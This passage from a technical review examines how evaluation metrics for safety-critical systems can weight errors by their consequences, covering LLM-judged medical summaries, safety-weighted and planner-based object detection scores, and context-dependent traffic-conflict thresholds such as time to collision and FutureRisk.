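Without limits, the omission lowers the total by only 6 points, and the patient's summary gets the top grade. Limiting the sub-score is not enough, because the other four sub-scores still bring the total to 79. Limiting the total works, but only if the judge model detects the omission. If neither summary mentions bleomycin, the judge model finds perfect agreement. Clegg and colleagues therefore consider such limits only a partial safeguard. Shared omissions may be fairly common, since the models read the same record and may have similar weaknesses.

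The judge model can also make mistakes. It may treat two medical abbreviations with the same meaning as different, or estimate a sub-score instead of calculating it. Some of the criteria are also vague. The system deducts points if the anaesthetist model writes "low oxygen" without a figure, although an anaesthetist would understand the warning. Such deductions can send harmless cases for review, and a high specificity score does not show whether the summary leaves out other risks.

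Clegg and colleagues report no error rates, so their prototype shows how a combined score can fail but not how often. They recommend that developers justify each weight by the harm it relates to and leave calculations to ordinary software that people can inspect. Neither step would reveal a risk that every model had missed. The only way they know to find such a risk is to have a person compare the summary with the patient's record, which is the work the judge model was supposed to save.

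## Weighting errors by their consequences in use

A medical summary that omits bleomycin and one that omits a childhood ear infection each leave out one item, but only the first omission could kill the patient. The usual scores for object detectors ignore such differences by counting every missed object equally. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) illustrates this with a street scene containing four vehicles. A detector that finds two of them has a recall of 50 percent. That score is the same whether the detector misses the nearest car, which could put its own vehicle in danger within seconds, or the furthest, which might never matter.

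The most common summary score, average precision, does not solve this. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) explains that it averages a detector's precision over many confidence thresholds, weighting each threshold by how much recall it adds. These weights apply to thresholds, not to individual objects, so a pedestrian in front of the car counts the same as one far away on the pavement.

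Suppose a test includes 100 pedestrians, 5 in the car's path and 95 on the pavement. The last column of the table gives each pedestrian in the car's path a weight of 1 and each one on the pavement 0.05.

| | Found in the car's path | Found on the pavement | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1 of 5 | 94 of 95 | 95% | 58% |
| Detector B | 5 of 5 | 85 of 95 | 90% | 95% |

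Detector A has the better recall but misses four of the five people the vehicle could hit. The exact weight hardly matters in this example, because B scores better whenever a pedestrian on the pavement counts for less than four ninths of one in the road. If the results were closer, the choice of weight would determine which detector scored better.

### Safety-weighted detection scores

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection* calculates such weights from the traffic situation. Each object gets three scores between 0 and 1, based on its distance from the car, whether it is on a collision course with the car, and the time to collision. Each score falls to zero beyond a limit the tester sets, such as 30 metres for distance. A weighted sum of the three scores gives the object's criticality. Safety-weighted recall is roughly the share of total criticality that belongs to objects the detector finds.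 A matching precision metric penalises detections of nonexistent objects most when they appear close to the car.

*Risk Ranked Recall* groups objects by their risk of collision and reports recall separately for each group. Good results on distant objects therefore cannot hide missed objects nearby, though the tester has to interpret several numbers instead of one.

Weighting sometimes barely changes the score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines the quality of each detection, its relevance to the car and how quickly it arrives. In three of four published results on virtual scenarios, its safety score was within 0.03 of plain recall. In the fourth, recall was 0.35 and the safety score was 0.58. Such a large gap is useful to a developer because it suggests that many of the misses mattered little. But the weights come from simple geometry,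 and any weight based on time to collision shares that measure's weakness at junctions.

A different proposal is to give the detector a third possible answer. Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, argue that recall and precision suit information retrieval, where correct results matter most, better than safety, where errors matter most. Their criticism of recall is somewhat unfair, because recall is one minus the miss rate, but their remedy is more useful. They set two confidence thresholds, treat scores above the upper one as "yes" and scores below the lower one as "no", and have the system make no safety-critical decision based on scores in between.

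With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, the invented detector from the first section would answer "I do not know" for 90 of the 500 images with a pedestrian and 361 of the 9,500 without. It would give that answer for 4.5 percent of all images but 18 percent of those with a pedestrian. Gharib and Bondavalli count the two groups separately because of such differences. The detector would still confidently miss 10 pedestrians and report 19 that do not exist. Gharib and Bondavalli treat such errors as insignificant because developers should set the thresholds to meet a tolerable hazard rate. For the most critical systems, that rate is below one in 100 million, which is too low to confirm with any ordinary set of test images.

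### When misses come in a row

The harm from a miss also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of video frames, and the car can stop in time if it recognises the pedestrian in at least one of three successive frames. The probability of missing all three depends on how strongly the errors are correlated between frames.

| Chance of missing the next frame after a miss | Chance of three misses in a row | Failures per 10,000 pedestrians |
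|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.1% | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 90% | 8.1% | 810 |
| 100% (fully correlated errors) | 10% | 1,000 |

All four versions have a recall of 90 percent per frame, but the last fails 100 times as often as the first. Strong correlation is likely in practice, since a person in dark clothes or half hidden by a van usually looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Testers can measure this correlation only by scoring sequences of frames. Pai's aircraft example avoids the problem because its limit applies to missed signs, not missed images.

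### From a confusion matrix to the whole car

Engineers can find out how a detector's errors affect the whole car by combining its confusion matrix with a model of the car's control software. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, work out a simple case. A car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the pavement, the car must stop at cell 56. If the pavement is empty or has another object on it, the car must not stop at cell 56. It must never stop before that cell. To let a computer check these requirements, Badithela and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

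The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure how often the detector gives each label in each true situation.
2. List every combination of position and speed the car can have, and look up what the controller would do next for each label.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the labels that would move the car from one combination to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.
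4. Use a program called a model checker to add up the probabilities of all the paths through the chain that meet the requirement.

In symbols, the probability of moving from state *s*<sub>1</sub> to state *s*<sub>2</sub> in the third step is

$$\Pr(s_1, s_2) = \sum_{y \in O(s_1, s_2)} C(y, x)$$

where *x* is what is really on the pavement, *C*(*y*, *x*) is the probability that the detector labels it *y*, and *O*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) is the set of labels that make the controller take the car from the first state to the second. Badithela and colleagues use this made-up detector as an example.

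| Detector's label | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting and the car starts at its top speed of ten cells per step. It can change speed by only one cell per step, so it has just enough room to stop and must slow down every time. The controller slows the car for an object as well as for a pedestrian, so confusing the two does no harm in the first nine steps. At the last step, only the correct label makes the car stop. The probability of stopping in the right place is therefore

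$$\left(\frac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.09$$

The paper prints 0.895, but the expression equals 0.0895, so a detector that recognises pedestrians two thirds of the time stops the car only 9 percent of the time.

The method assumes that the detector's errors at successive steps are independent. If this detector gave the same label at all ten steps, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which would happen 67 percent of the time. Assuming independence makes the result too pessimistic here, because the car needs a long run of helpful labels. The same assumption would make the result too optimistic in the previous example, where one correct frame out of three was enough. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the calculation is conservative.

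Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none. Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall, but no single setting was best for both requirements. Speed had a similar effect. A car limited to one cell per step can stop almost immediately for a pedestrian, but it also has a 2/15 probability of stopping needlessly for an object, because one wrong label is enough to stop it.

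The calculation can also run in reverse, from a requirement on the car to a requirement on the detector. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, gives an example in which the required probability of responding correctly to a pedestrian falls with the distance *d* to the crossing:

$$P_{\text{ped}} \ge 0.99\,(1 - 0.1d)$$

For the controller in the example, the detector must therefore recognise at least 96 percent of pedestrians at a distance of one unit and 71 percent at five. It needs to recognise only 30 percent of other objects, since the car usually behaves correctly even when the detector mislabels them. The target is only an illustration, and it falls to zero at ten units. But a supplier could test its detector against such limits without access to the rest of the car, and each limit would have a stated reason.

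### Labels that match the planner

An ordinary confusion matrix counts every pedestrian separately. If three people are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds two, the matrix records two successes and a failure, although the planner would stop whether the detector found two people or three. Badithela and colleagues' later paper, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023), therefore replaces object classes with propositions that the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian". A scene with a pedestrian and a bin has the label "pedestrian and object". If the planner responds differently to bicycles, the matrix needs a proposition about bicycles too.

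The paper also uses a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance, because a detector that often misses people 50 metres away may do much better at 10 metres. On part of the nuScenes driving recordings, this doubled the calculated probability of meeting the requirements at low speeds. The proposition labels also raised the probability. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20 percent. With the proposition labels, the same detector was right in 22 of the 81 images that contained only pedestrians, or 27 percent. It was poorly suited to this purpose because it used a single camera and its developers had trained it on other data. Even with the more favourable counting, the car would rarely have behaved correctly.

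A proposition can also be too lax. If "there is a pedestrian" covers everything within a certain distance, a detector that misses a pedestrian in front of the car is still scored as correct if it detects another behind the car. Badithela's thesis chapter therefore divides each band into patches about as wide as a car and checks the proposition in each patch. It tests this method on about 6,000 nuScenes samples with a better, laser-based detector. The percentages below are calculated from the chapter's published counts.

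| How errors are counted | Recognised within 10 m | Recognised at 11–20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian separately | 64% | 66% |
| "There is a pedestrian" in the whole band | 72% | 74% |
| "There is a pedestrian" in each patch | 65% | 65% |

The last two rows include only bands or patches with pedestrians and no other objects. Most of the apparent improvement disappears once the detector has to find the pedestrian in the right place. In the chapter's calculations for the whole car, the probability of stopping for a pedestrian was highest with whole bands, lower with patches and lowest when each pedestrian counted separately. A less conservative result is therefore an improvement only if the labels match the information the planner needs.

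None of these versions comes close to the failure rate a car would need, which might be one in a million or less. According to the chapter, this is partly because of the detector and partly because there is no tracking software to follow an object from one frame to the next. When the detector's accuracy was varied, the probability of stopping approached 1 only once the detector recognised more than 99 percent of pedestrians. The method also assumes that only the car moves and that the detector always locates objects correctly, so it cannot yet handle a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

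### Scoring errors by the change in the planned path

Writing down a planner's rules is hard when the planner is itself a neural network. Philion and colleagues avoid this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) by running a planner twice, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output. The more the two plans differ, the worse the detector's score. Their metric, planning KL-divergence or PKL, is

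$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{0<\Delta<T} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

where *p*(*x*<sub>*t*+Δ</sub>) is the planner's probability for each position the car might occupy at a time Δ after the present moment *t*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are identical. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the predictions as extending up to four seconds ahead.

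Suppose that, with the true objects, the planner gives a 90 percent probability that the car will have stopped two seconds from now and a 10 percent probability that it will still be moving. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the road, the probabilities change to 20 and 80 percent. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

If the detector instead misses someone on a distant pavement and the probability of stopping drops only to 88 percent, the divergence is about 0.002. The first error counts almost 600 times as much as the second, without anyone choosing a weight for either.

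Philion and colleagues trained their planner on about 1.2 million car trajectories from nuScenes. To compare PKL with human judgement, they generated scenes in which PKL and standard metrics disagreed, and people agreed with PKL 79 percent of the time. This is good evidence that PKL captures something the standard metrics miss. But people's opinions about a traffic scene are weaker evidence than crashes would be, and the experiment does not show how often the metrics disagree in ordinary driving.

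*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes) ranked three detectors in the same order overall. The two metrics differed more in dense traffic, at junctions and at higher speeds. For one detector, PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving very slowly, while mean average precision was about 0.5 in both cases. A missed object matters less to a car that isn't moving. The paper also identifies a flaw in the planner, which is not given the car's route. At a junction, the planner may therefore be unable to determine whether the car will turn left or right, and so which objects matter.

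### When the planner hides an error

PKL is only as reliable as its planner. If the planner in the example ignored pedestrians, it would give a 20 percent probability of stopping whether or not the detector found the person in the road. The divergence for a missed pedestrian would then be zero, the same as for a perfect detection.

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, found a similar case in real data. In one nuScenes scene, a car turns right at a junction while two others pass in front of it. The researchers deleted the nearest car, the one most likely to be in the way, from a detector's output. Safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, as it should, but PKL also fell, from 3.67 to 3.31, which counts as an improvement.

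In the same scene, a second detector reported two nonexistent cars almost directly ahead, yet its PKL was only 0.68. When the researchers added a third nonexistent object, PKL rose to 20.74. A low PKL therefore does not rule out a serious error, though a single scene cannot show how often PKL goes wrong.

Rønnestad and colleagues then compared the two approaches on several hundred scenes, using a version of the F-score that combines safety-weighted precision and recall.

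| Scenes | Rank correlation, all scenes | Rank correlation, at most four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own output | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Some nearby cars deleted | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Some nonexistent cars added | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both metrics got worse when the researchers introduced errors near the car, but PKL was more sensitive to nonexistent cars and the weighted score to missing ones. PKL also combines both kinds of error in one number, whereas safety-weighted precision and recall largely separate them. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. Two of them, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, have an interest in this result because they developed the criticality weights, but the low correlations support it. The researchers did not drive a car with either detector, so the study cannot show which metric is right when the two disagree.

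### More recent metrics

Some newer metrics try to account for consequences without running a full planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes Planning-aware Average Precision, which calculates ordinary average precision over only the objects that are visible and significantly affect the car's path. It also measures position errors at an object's corners rather than its centre. If a detector gets the direction of a 12-metre trailer wrong by 10 degrees, the centre may be exactly right while the ends are about a metre out, possibly in the next lane. The same error for a pedestrian moves the edges by a few centimetres, so measuring at the corners penalises it much less.

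*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each error by how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision. It works without a planner because developers want to compare detectors early, before the rest of the software exists, so the score cannot include anything the planner would do to recover. For example, the car might slow down when the detector finds the object a moment later. Only closed-loop testing can show this kind of recovery.

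Two other recent papers use consequences to decide how much computing a detector needs. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) places hypothetical objects around the car and checks whether the planner would have to react. The detector then examines only the parts of the image where an object would require a reaction. When these regions were chosen for the planner in use, the method had the highest precision in five of six comparisons. It processed 3.6 to 5.1 times fewer pixels than whole-image detection, with no significant difference in F-score. That doesn't prove the two are equally safe, because events that require braking are rare and a small test can easily miss a difference.

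*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) examines when a detector that uses more compute would change what the car does. It runs planners on 1,440 moments from 60 recorded scenarios, giving them in turn the true objects, the objects a low-compute detector would report, and the objects a full detector would report. The result depends heavily on whether the detection errors are realistic. A simulated error model predicted that the full detector's recall would be 0.34 higher than the low-compute detector's, but the measured difference was 0.12, so the simulation exaggerated how often the better detector would affect the car's decisions.

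### Choosing a metric from a description of the task

Medical imaging has a similar problem, because the same kind of software may be used to count tumours, measure them or guide surgery. *Metrics Reloaded*, which Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues published in 2024, describes a procedure for choosing metrics that an international group of experts developed through repeated rounds of questionnaires. Users first fill in a structured description of their task, called a problem fingerprint, which covers what matters to the doctor, the size and shape of the structures, the quality of the reference data, and the kind of output the software gives. They then follow decision trees from the fingerprint to suitable metrics, with known pitfalls marked along the way.

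Consider software that looks for small lesions in a brain scan. A common score for outlining structures is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the software's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Suppose a scan contains one lesion of 10,000 pixels and nine of 10 pixels each. The software outlines the large one perfectly and misses all the others. Its Dice score is

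$$\frac{2 \times 10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 10{,}090} \approx 0.996$$

although it has found only one lesion in ten. If the doctor needs to know whether new lesions have appeared, this is a nearly perfect score for a useless result.

Scoring each lesion separately does not fully solve the problem. If the software places a 3-by-3-pixel lesion one pixel to the side, the Dice score is 0.67. The same shift for a 100-by-100-pixel lesion gives 0.99. One pixel may be well within the variation between two experts' hand-drawn outlines. *Metrics Reloaded* recommends overlap scores by default but makes an exception for structures that are consistently small when the reference outlines may be inaccurate.

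For this task, the fingerprint would record that the doctor cares about individual lesions, that most are only a few pixels wide, and that their outlines are uncertain. The tester could reasonably treat the task as detection rather than outlining, count a lesion as found if the software's mark is close to its centre, and report the share of lesions found at a fixed number of false alarms per scan. A hospital could then use net benefit to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. If a doctor instead wanted to measure how much a large tumour had shrunk, the same software would need a score based on the tumour's outline or volume.

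A written description makes it harder to pick a metric just because it is popular or because a product does well on it. The recommendations still rest on agreement among experts, which does not show that hospitals using these metrics would choose software that is better for patients.

### What tailoring costs

A score tailored to one planner may be wrong for another. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* compared how two published planners ranked the moments when the choice of detector mattered. With simulated errors, the rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.81, so the planners mostly agreed but would have given some errors quite different weights. With real detector errors, one of the planners, a simple rule for following other vehicles, changed its plan so rarely that the researchers could not make the comparison. Nearly all the detector's errors were harmless to that planner, but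 they might not be harmless to one that also had to watch for crossing traffic.

A new planner can change the choice of detector. In an invented example, a slow car needs to see pedestrians up to 30 metres away, and a faster one up to 50 metres. Half of the pedestrians within 50 metres are within 30 metres.

| | Recall up to 30 m | Recall from 30 to 50 m | Score for the slow car | Score for the fast car |
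|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 98% | 80% | 98% | 89% |
| Detector D | 96% | 94% | 96% | 95% |

C is better for the slow car and D for the fast one. If one supplier reports 98 percent for C in a slow car and another reports 95 percent for D in a fast car, a buyer who compares the two numbers will choose the wrong detector for the fast car. A software update that raises the car's speed limit would also make the old score outdated, even though the detector has not changed.

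Using the same planner to score every system, as PKL does, keeps scores comparable, but the scores then describe how errors affect that planner and not the one in the car. Fixed weights for distance and time to collision have the same advantage and a similar drawback. A company that tailors the metric to its own system can choose weights after seeing the results to make its worst errors count for little. It should therefore fix the propositions, weights and planner before the test.

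Developers can make rescoring easier by saving the detector's full output for every frame, along with the true objects. They can then recalculate any of these scores for a new planner without driving the test routes again, although they would need new recordings for new driving conditions. A buyer comparing detectors from several suppliers still needs a common score, such as recall by distance, even if it ignores much of what matters in use. The tailored score is worth the extra work for deciding whether a particular car is fit for the road, because a detector that performs very well on average may still miss the few people its car is about to hit.

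## Adjusting metrics to operating conditions

Changing the road, weather or traffic can make a score as misleading as changing the planner can. For *Conflict-Based safety evaluations at unsignalized intersections using surrogate safety measures*, Singh, Das and Ghosh (2024) filmed five junctions without traffic lights in Bhopal, India, where motorcycles, auto rickshaws and cars share the road without keeping to lanes. They concluded that a time to collision below 1.15 seconds marks a high-risk encounter between a vehicle and the one ahead. Many researchers use 1.5 seconds, a value that *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment of a Vehicle-to-Infrastructure based Road Hazard Warning system* (2020) takes from software by the US Federal Highway Administration. A time to collision of 1.3 seconds is therefore dangerous by the 1.5-second threshold but not by the one from Bhopal.

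The Bhopal threshold is 23 percent below the usual one. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, cite this difference as a sign that thresholds are specific to a site and a study. Some of the difference may also come from how time to collision is calculated. They report that the simple formula, which treats both vehicles as moving along one line, can give a value about 20 percent different from that of a formula that includes the vehicles' shapes and turning, even below 1.5 seconds.

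### Why one threshold does not fit every road

Physics alone rules out a universal threshold. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, a driver who reacts after *ρ* seconds and then brakes at a rate *a* can only just avoid contact from a time to collision of

$$\rho + \frac{v}{2a}$$

where *v* is the closing speed. The table gives this limit for a driver who reacts after one second.

| Closing speed | Dry road (braking at 8 m/s²) | Wet road (braking at 4 m/s²) |
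|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| 10 m/s | 1.6 s | 2.3 s |
| 20 m/s | 2.3 s | 3.5 s |

A threshold of 1.5 seconds leaves this driver enough time in only one of the six cases. From 1.15 seconds, the driver could avoid contact on the dry road only at closing speeds below 2.4 metres per second. The Bhopal value is therefore not a physical limit. Singh and colleagues found it without crash data, using k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into groups of similar values.

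How much margin is safe depends on the situation and the road user. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that a time to collision of 3 seconds could be dangerous at motorway speed but not for a driver slowing down towards a city junction. Two cars that cross the same spot 2 seconds apart may be close to an accident, while cyclists often pass each other with that margin. *UAV-Based Road Feature Database Construction for Traffic Engineering*, a review of research using drones, similarly reports that rules designed for cars could not be applied unchanged to motorcycle-heavy traffic at junctions in Taipei, Bangkok and Mumbai.

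The choice of threshold can change which drivers appear dangerous. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving the cut-off for harsh braking changes both the number of events counted and how drivers rank against one another. *hia-gat* (2026), a system that predicts motorway conflicts, labels roughly 5 to 14 percent of moments as risky when the time-to-collision threshold is 0.5 seconds, and far more when the threshold is 1.5 seconds and close lane changes are also included.

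Some measures are less sensitive to the choice of threshold. *PRISA* (2026), a system that monitors junctions with roadside laser scanners, predicts how much time will separate two vehicles at the point where their paths cross. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 2.4 seconds only modestly increased the number of conflicts counted at each site. The count is therefore stable over this range, but it can still be wrong.

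### Tables, learned metrics and moving thresholds

Developers can look up the threshold in a table of conditions, learn the metric from examples of different contexts, or adjust the threshold while the system runs.

TCAS, the collision-warning system in airliners, takes its warning times from a table, with longer times at higher altitudes. Developers of language models do something similar when they set stricter safeguards for the public than for vetted users. A table is easy to inspect, and a regulator can object to a single entry. It can also list several levels of severity for one location. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level for the analysis of conflict risk at tunnel toll plaza* (2022) counts a time to collision below 3 seconds as a slight conflict and one below 1.5 seconds as a severe one.

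Any adjustment to a threshold needs a sound reason. *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which simulates a hurricane evacuation, uses a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 seconds for human drivers but 0.5 seconds for automated cars because they react faster. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, half a second leaves a gap of 5 metres. Even a car that reacted instantly would have to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The lower threshold also favours automated cars in any comparison with human drivers, since a close call at 1 second counts against a human driver but not against an automated car.

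Tables also grow quickly: four kinds of weather, three types of road and three speed ranges make 36 entries. A developer with 200 recorded near-crashes would have fewer than six per entry on average. It would also be unclear which entry to use when a condition falls between two categories, such as a damp road. A learned metric avoids these boundaries by treating speed, distance and surroundings as continuous inputs.

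### How FutureRisk calculates a required safety time

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents FutureRisk, a metric that combines a physical formula with learned corrections. It gives a path that a car has already driven a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the car came closer to an unsafe state or stayed near one for longer. It covers four seconds of driving at a time, divided into 20 steps.

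It starts with the safety time that a car needs in relation to one nearby road user:

$$\text{required time} = \text{reaction time} + \frac{\text{closing speed}}{\text{available braking}} + \text{uncertainty margin}$$

With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 6 m/s², the formula gives 2.7 seconds before the margin is added. The reaction time, braking and margin depend on the type of road user, and the formula has fixed upper and lower limits.

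A neural network then adjusts this value for context, such as the type of encounter and how the two vehicles have been moving. It outputs a range of possible required times instead of a single time. Luo and colleagues limit the correction so that the median of this range stays between half and twice the physical value, here between 1.3 and 5.3 seconds.

A second part of the network estimates when, if ever, a critical event will happen, meaning a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre by either road user. Luo and colleagues train this estimate on its own labels so that the definition of an event does not depend on the required time. The two estimates together give the risk, which is the probability that a critical event happens before the required time has passed. Suppose the required time is equally likely to be 2 or 3 seconds, and the probability of an event is 10 percent within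 2 seconds and 30 percent within 3. The risk is the average, 20 percent.

The last step combines the risks *R<sub>j</sub>* from all nearby road users:

$$R = 1 - \prod_j (1 - R_j)$$

Two vehicles with risks of 20 and 10 percent give a combined risk of 28 percent, while ten vehicles with risks of 5 percent each give 40 percent. A car in dense traffic therefore scores worse than one on an empty road, even if it drives equally well. For this reason, Luo and colleagues compare paths only when the surrounding traffic is the same.

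The factor of two is a weaker safeguard than it seems. By the formula used for the table above, the driver in the example can avoid contact from 1.8 seconds, but the network may reduce the median to 1.3 seconds, when the gap is 13.3 metres. The car covers 10 metres before the driver reacts, and stopping in the remaining 3.3 metres would require braking at 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage. Only an uncertainty margin of at least a second would prevent this.

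Another learned correction adjusts the risk from each road user before the last step. It can multiply or divide the odds by as much as 7.4, which could turn a risk of 10 percent into 45 percent or 1.5 percent. Luo and colleagues say that about 70 percent of each score remains attributable to the physical formula. But their calculation only compares the size of this correction with the score before it. That earlier score already includes the learned event times and the learned change to the required time, so the formula's true share must be smaller.

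### How well FutureRisk recognises danger

Luo and colleagues tested the metric on 1,656 windows from DeepAccident, a set of simulated accidents. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the metric distinguished windows with a collision from those without.

| Metric | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 |
| Best version of time to collision | 0.685 |
| Generalised surrogate safety measure | 0.567 |
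| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0.529 |

The comparison favors FutureRisk because it was trained on other windows from the same dataset. The generalised surrogate safety measure was trained on real traffic, without any of these simulated crashes. An older learned measure that the team did retrain on DeepAccident reached only 0.662, but its area under the precision-recall curve was closer to FutureRisk's, at 0.452 compared with 0.490.

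When only the event times were learned and the physical formula was left uncorrected, the area was 0.731, so the learned corrections account for somewhat more than half of FutureRisk's lead over time to collision. Without separate training for the event times, the area rose slightly, to 0.821, but the score became much worse at ranking paths that had not ended in a collision. Its rank correlation with the hardest evasive manoeuvre fell from 0.28 to 0.08. Even 0.28 is weak, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the worst metric at recognising collisions, reached 0.36.

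Luo and colleagues tested whether FutureRisk transfers by applying it without retraining to 3,679 windows from Bench2Drive, where the area under the curve was 0.827. Bench2Drive has no collision labels, so they counted a collision whenever the outlines of two vehicles overlapped. FutureRisk was trained using the same overlap test, which agreed poorly with DeepAccident's collision labels. The good result may therefore show that the network can reproduce the test on new data rather than that it can detect crashes. The generalised surrogate safety measure, which was not trained on the test, scored 0.817 on the same windows.

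The comparison of planners is smaller still, covering four planners from Bench2Drive on 13 to 15 clips each, all of one type of accident scene. FutureRisk and the collision rate agree on the two safest planners but reverse the other two, UniAD and VAD, almost entirely because of one clip. In that clip, VAD hits nothing within the four seconds but ends up 3.4 metres from another vehicle and closing at about 4 metres per second. The collision rate misses this danger because of the time limit and counts the clip as safe, while FutureRisk gives it 0.975. But UniAD crashes in the same clip and gets a slightly lower FutureRisk score, 0.962. AD-MLP, the second-safest planner by both measures, uses only the car's own motion and has no view of the road, which suggests that these clips are weak evidence of which planners drive safely.

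In another experiment, Luo and colleagues took one collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps until it cleared the other vehicle easily, at 6 metres. A score based on time to collision jumped from 1 to 0 within 2 centimetres, while FutureRisk changed smoothly, by 0.19 in total. Smoothness is useful when sensors are slightly inaccurate, but such a small change between a crash and a wide miss leaves little room to set an acceptance threshold. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true value for such fine differences in risk, so they can check the score only against indirect evidence.

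### Other ways to learn a safety metric

In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) propose the generalised surrogate safety measure. It learns from ordinary driving how much space road users normally leave each other in a given context, and treats much smaller spacing as a sign of danger. It uses extreme value theory to quantify how unusual the spacing is. In the team's earlier 2024 version, a conflict with an intensity of 1,000 occurs once in 1,000 encounters of the same kind.

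The measure needs no crash records, so it can learn from very large datasets. Its training data, which Jiao and colleagues published separately, come from German motorways, American city streets and the SHRP2 study of everyday driving. The 2024 version learned only from lane changes on German motorways. Jiao and colleagues tested it on near-crashes from the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States, and found that it gave effective warnings for many types of conflict. This is encouraging evidence that the measure transfers to new conditions, because the country, roads and manoeuvres all differed from those in the training data.

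PRISMA, a method from de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, uses recordings to predict what the surrounding traffic will do next. It then simulates how the car or its driver would respond to each possible future and counts the crashes. The probability of a crash *C* in a situation *x* is

$$P(C \mid x) = \int P(C \mid x, y)\,p(y \mid x)\,dy$$

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely each future *y* is, according to the recordings. Suppose that the car ahead keeps its speed 90 percent of the time, brakes gently 9 percent of the time and brakes hard 1 percent of the time, and that the simulated car crashes in none, 1 percent and 50 percent of these futures. The crash probability is then about 0.6 percent. In a city where drivers brake hard three times as often, it rises to 1.6 percent. Simulation is too slow to use while driving, so the method fits a curve to the results in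 advance.

De Gelder and colleagues illustrated PRISMA with one car following another, using recordings of American traffic. When given an older measure's assumptions, PRISMA reproduced that measure's results. They also applied it to three situations whose outcomes they knew from the physics, ranging from one where no crash was possible to one that ended in a crash. They argue that risk has no true value to compare against. Beyond these tests, they therefore checked only whether the estimated risk changed in the expected directions, and a measure could pass that check with estimates wrong by a factor of ten.

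Ordinal learning avoids absolute values altogether. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, train a score on pairs of moments, one of which is more dangerous than the other. Some pairs come from a single crash or near-crash, where danger grows as the event develops. Others compare a dangerous event with a normal one, or a recorded moment with a version altered according to simple physics. If *R*(*A*) and *R*(*B*) are the scores of two moments, the model's probability that *A* is the more dangerous is

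$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

so a difference of 2 points corresponds to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the known pairs.

Li and colleagues tested the score as a collision warning on the 100-Car and SHRP2 data. They report that it gave fewer false warnings and earlier true ones than existing measures, including on data unlike the training data. This is a more direct test than PRISMA's because the recordings contain real crashes and near-crashes. But a ranking does not show where danger begins, so somebody still has to choose a threshold.

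| Metric | What it learns | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | Required safety times and the timing of critical events | Simulated collisions |
| Generalised surrogate safety measure | Normal spacing in each context | Real near-crashes, for the 2024 version |
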